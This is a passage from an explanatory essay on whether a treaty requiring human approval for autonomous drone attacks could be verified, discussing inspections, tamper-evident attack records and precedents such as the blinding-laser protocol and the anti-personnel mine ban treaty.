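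### Could anyone check?

An agreement helps most where each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, as in the middle version of the two-state game. Even if the military powers signed one, signing would not make either side sure, so each would want to verify for itself that the other still had people approving attacks, or at least kept its weapons within the agreed limits.

Older arms-control treaties relied on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. A drone that waits for approval and one that does not may differ only in a line of code, which a neutron detector could not find. Anyone with access to the drone could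 also change that line within hours of an inspection.

A treaty could require armies to record every attack, including the sensor images, the time and the name of the person who approved it. To make later edits detectable, armies could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it. If another state accused an army, the army would open the record and show that it matched the code.

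This would stop a government from inventing an approval after a scandal, but it would not stop software from entering a false approval at the time, or an army from never recording the attacks it wants to hide. A drone that has lost its link cannot report what it did in its final minute. Even an accurate record would not show how carefully an officer reviewed a strike, because one who approves it after a few seconds leaves the same entry as one who studied the evidence.

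Limits on visible features would need less cooperation. States could agree not to field attack drones without an antenna or a cable, because nobody could call off such a drone. The drones at Zaporizhzhia would have broken this rule, and investigators could have proved it from the wreckage. But a state could fit an antenna to every drone and never use it. Limits on range or flight time would shrink the area a drone can search, but armies would resist them because they would also restrict drones that a pilot controls throughout. A ban on the onboard computer would be even worse, because the same cheap module can also steer a drone home.

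Inspectors could also ask to examine the weapons and their software. If 100 of an army's 1,000 drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who tested 20 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the inspection is a surprise. If the army had an evening's warning, and that was enough time to load approved software onto all 1,000 drones, the inspectors would find no forbidden software.

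Inspecting the code is also difficult because governments guard it closely. An enemy who knows what a drone looks for can work out how to fool it. Türkiye accepted the September elements on the understanding that they require nobody to share source code or training data. Even with access to the code, inspectors might not learn enough from it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for working out what goes on inside a neural network are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

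They suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control on AI, and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. In September, the American delegation similarly proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to these weapons. States could show each other their training, their tests and their rules for switching on automatic modes. These measures would not catch a state determined to cheat or remove the pressure that jamming creates. But if a state would drop human approval only if it thought its rival probably had, partial evidence can be enough to reassure it.

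### Two precedents

States have banned a weapon through the CCW before, without inspections. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had both developed such lasers, but no army depended on them yet. Both countries and Russia later joined the ban. The Red Cross cites the protocol as proof that early action works.

The ban on blinding lasers was easy to accept because it was narrow. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their rangefinders and target designators, which can also damage eyes. For autonomous weapons, the experts chose a definition based on capability. Makers can't avoid it by pointing to their intentions, but it covers many more weapons that armies want to keep. The time for early action has also largely passed. A blinding laser offered little that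 a rifle could not do, but an autonomous drone can reach a target when jamming has made a piloted one useless.

The CCW has not restricted another weapon since the mid-1990s, though it did adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions. States that wanted further restrictions negotiated them outside the CCW. After they failed to get a ban on anti-personnel mines through the CCW in 1996, Canada invited willing governments that October to sign one within 14 months, and they did so in December 1997. Other states agreed to a ban on cluster munitions in the same way in 2008.

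The mine treaty resembles the current proposal more closely than the laser protocol does. It bans mines that are set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The Red Cross has borrowed this wording almost exactly for autonomous weapons. Mines that a soldier sets off after seeing the enemy remain legal. For mines, most of the world's governments have therefore already agreed that a person must make the decision to kill.

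The mine ban treaty also had an advantage that a treaty on software would lack, because governments can count mines and destroy them in front of witnesses, and volunteers can find any laid in breach of the ban. Even so, China, India, Russia and the United States never joined. The treaty held well as long as its members did not expect to fight one of those countries on their own soil.

That changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where Russian forces have laid vast numbers of mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which is not bound by the treaty, and said that their security required them to leave. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension and a country at war remains bound until the war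 ends. About 160 states remain in the treaty, so it hasn't collapsed.

A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would probably face the same strain, and leaving it would be quicker. A country whose drones can already choose targets would only have to change a setting, while a country that withdraws from the mine treaty must give six months' notice and then make or buy mines and lay them.
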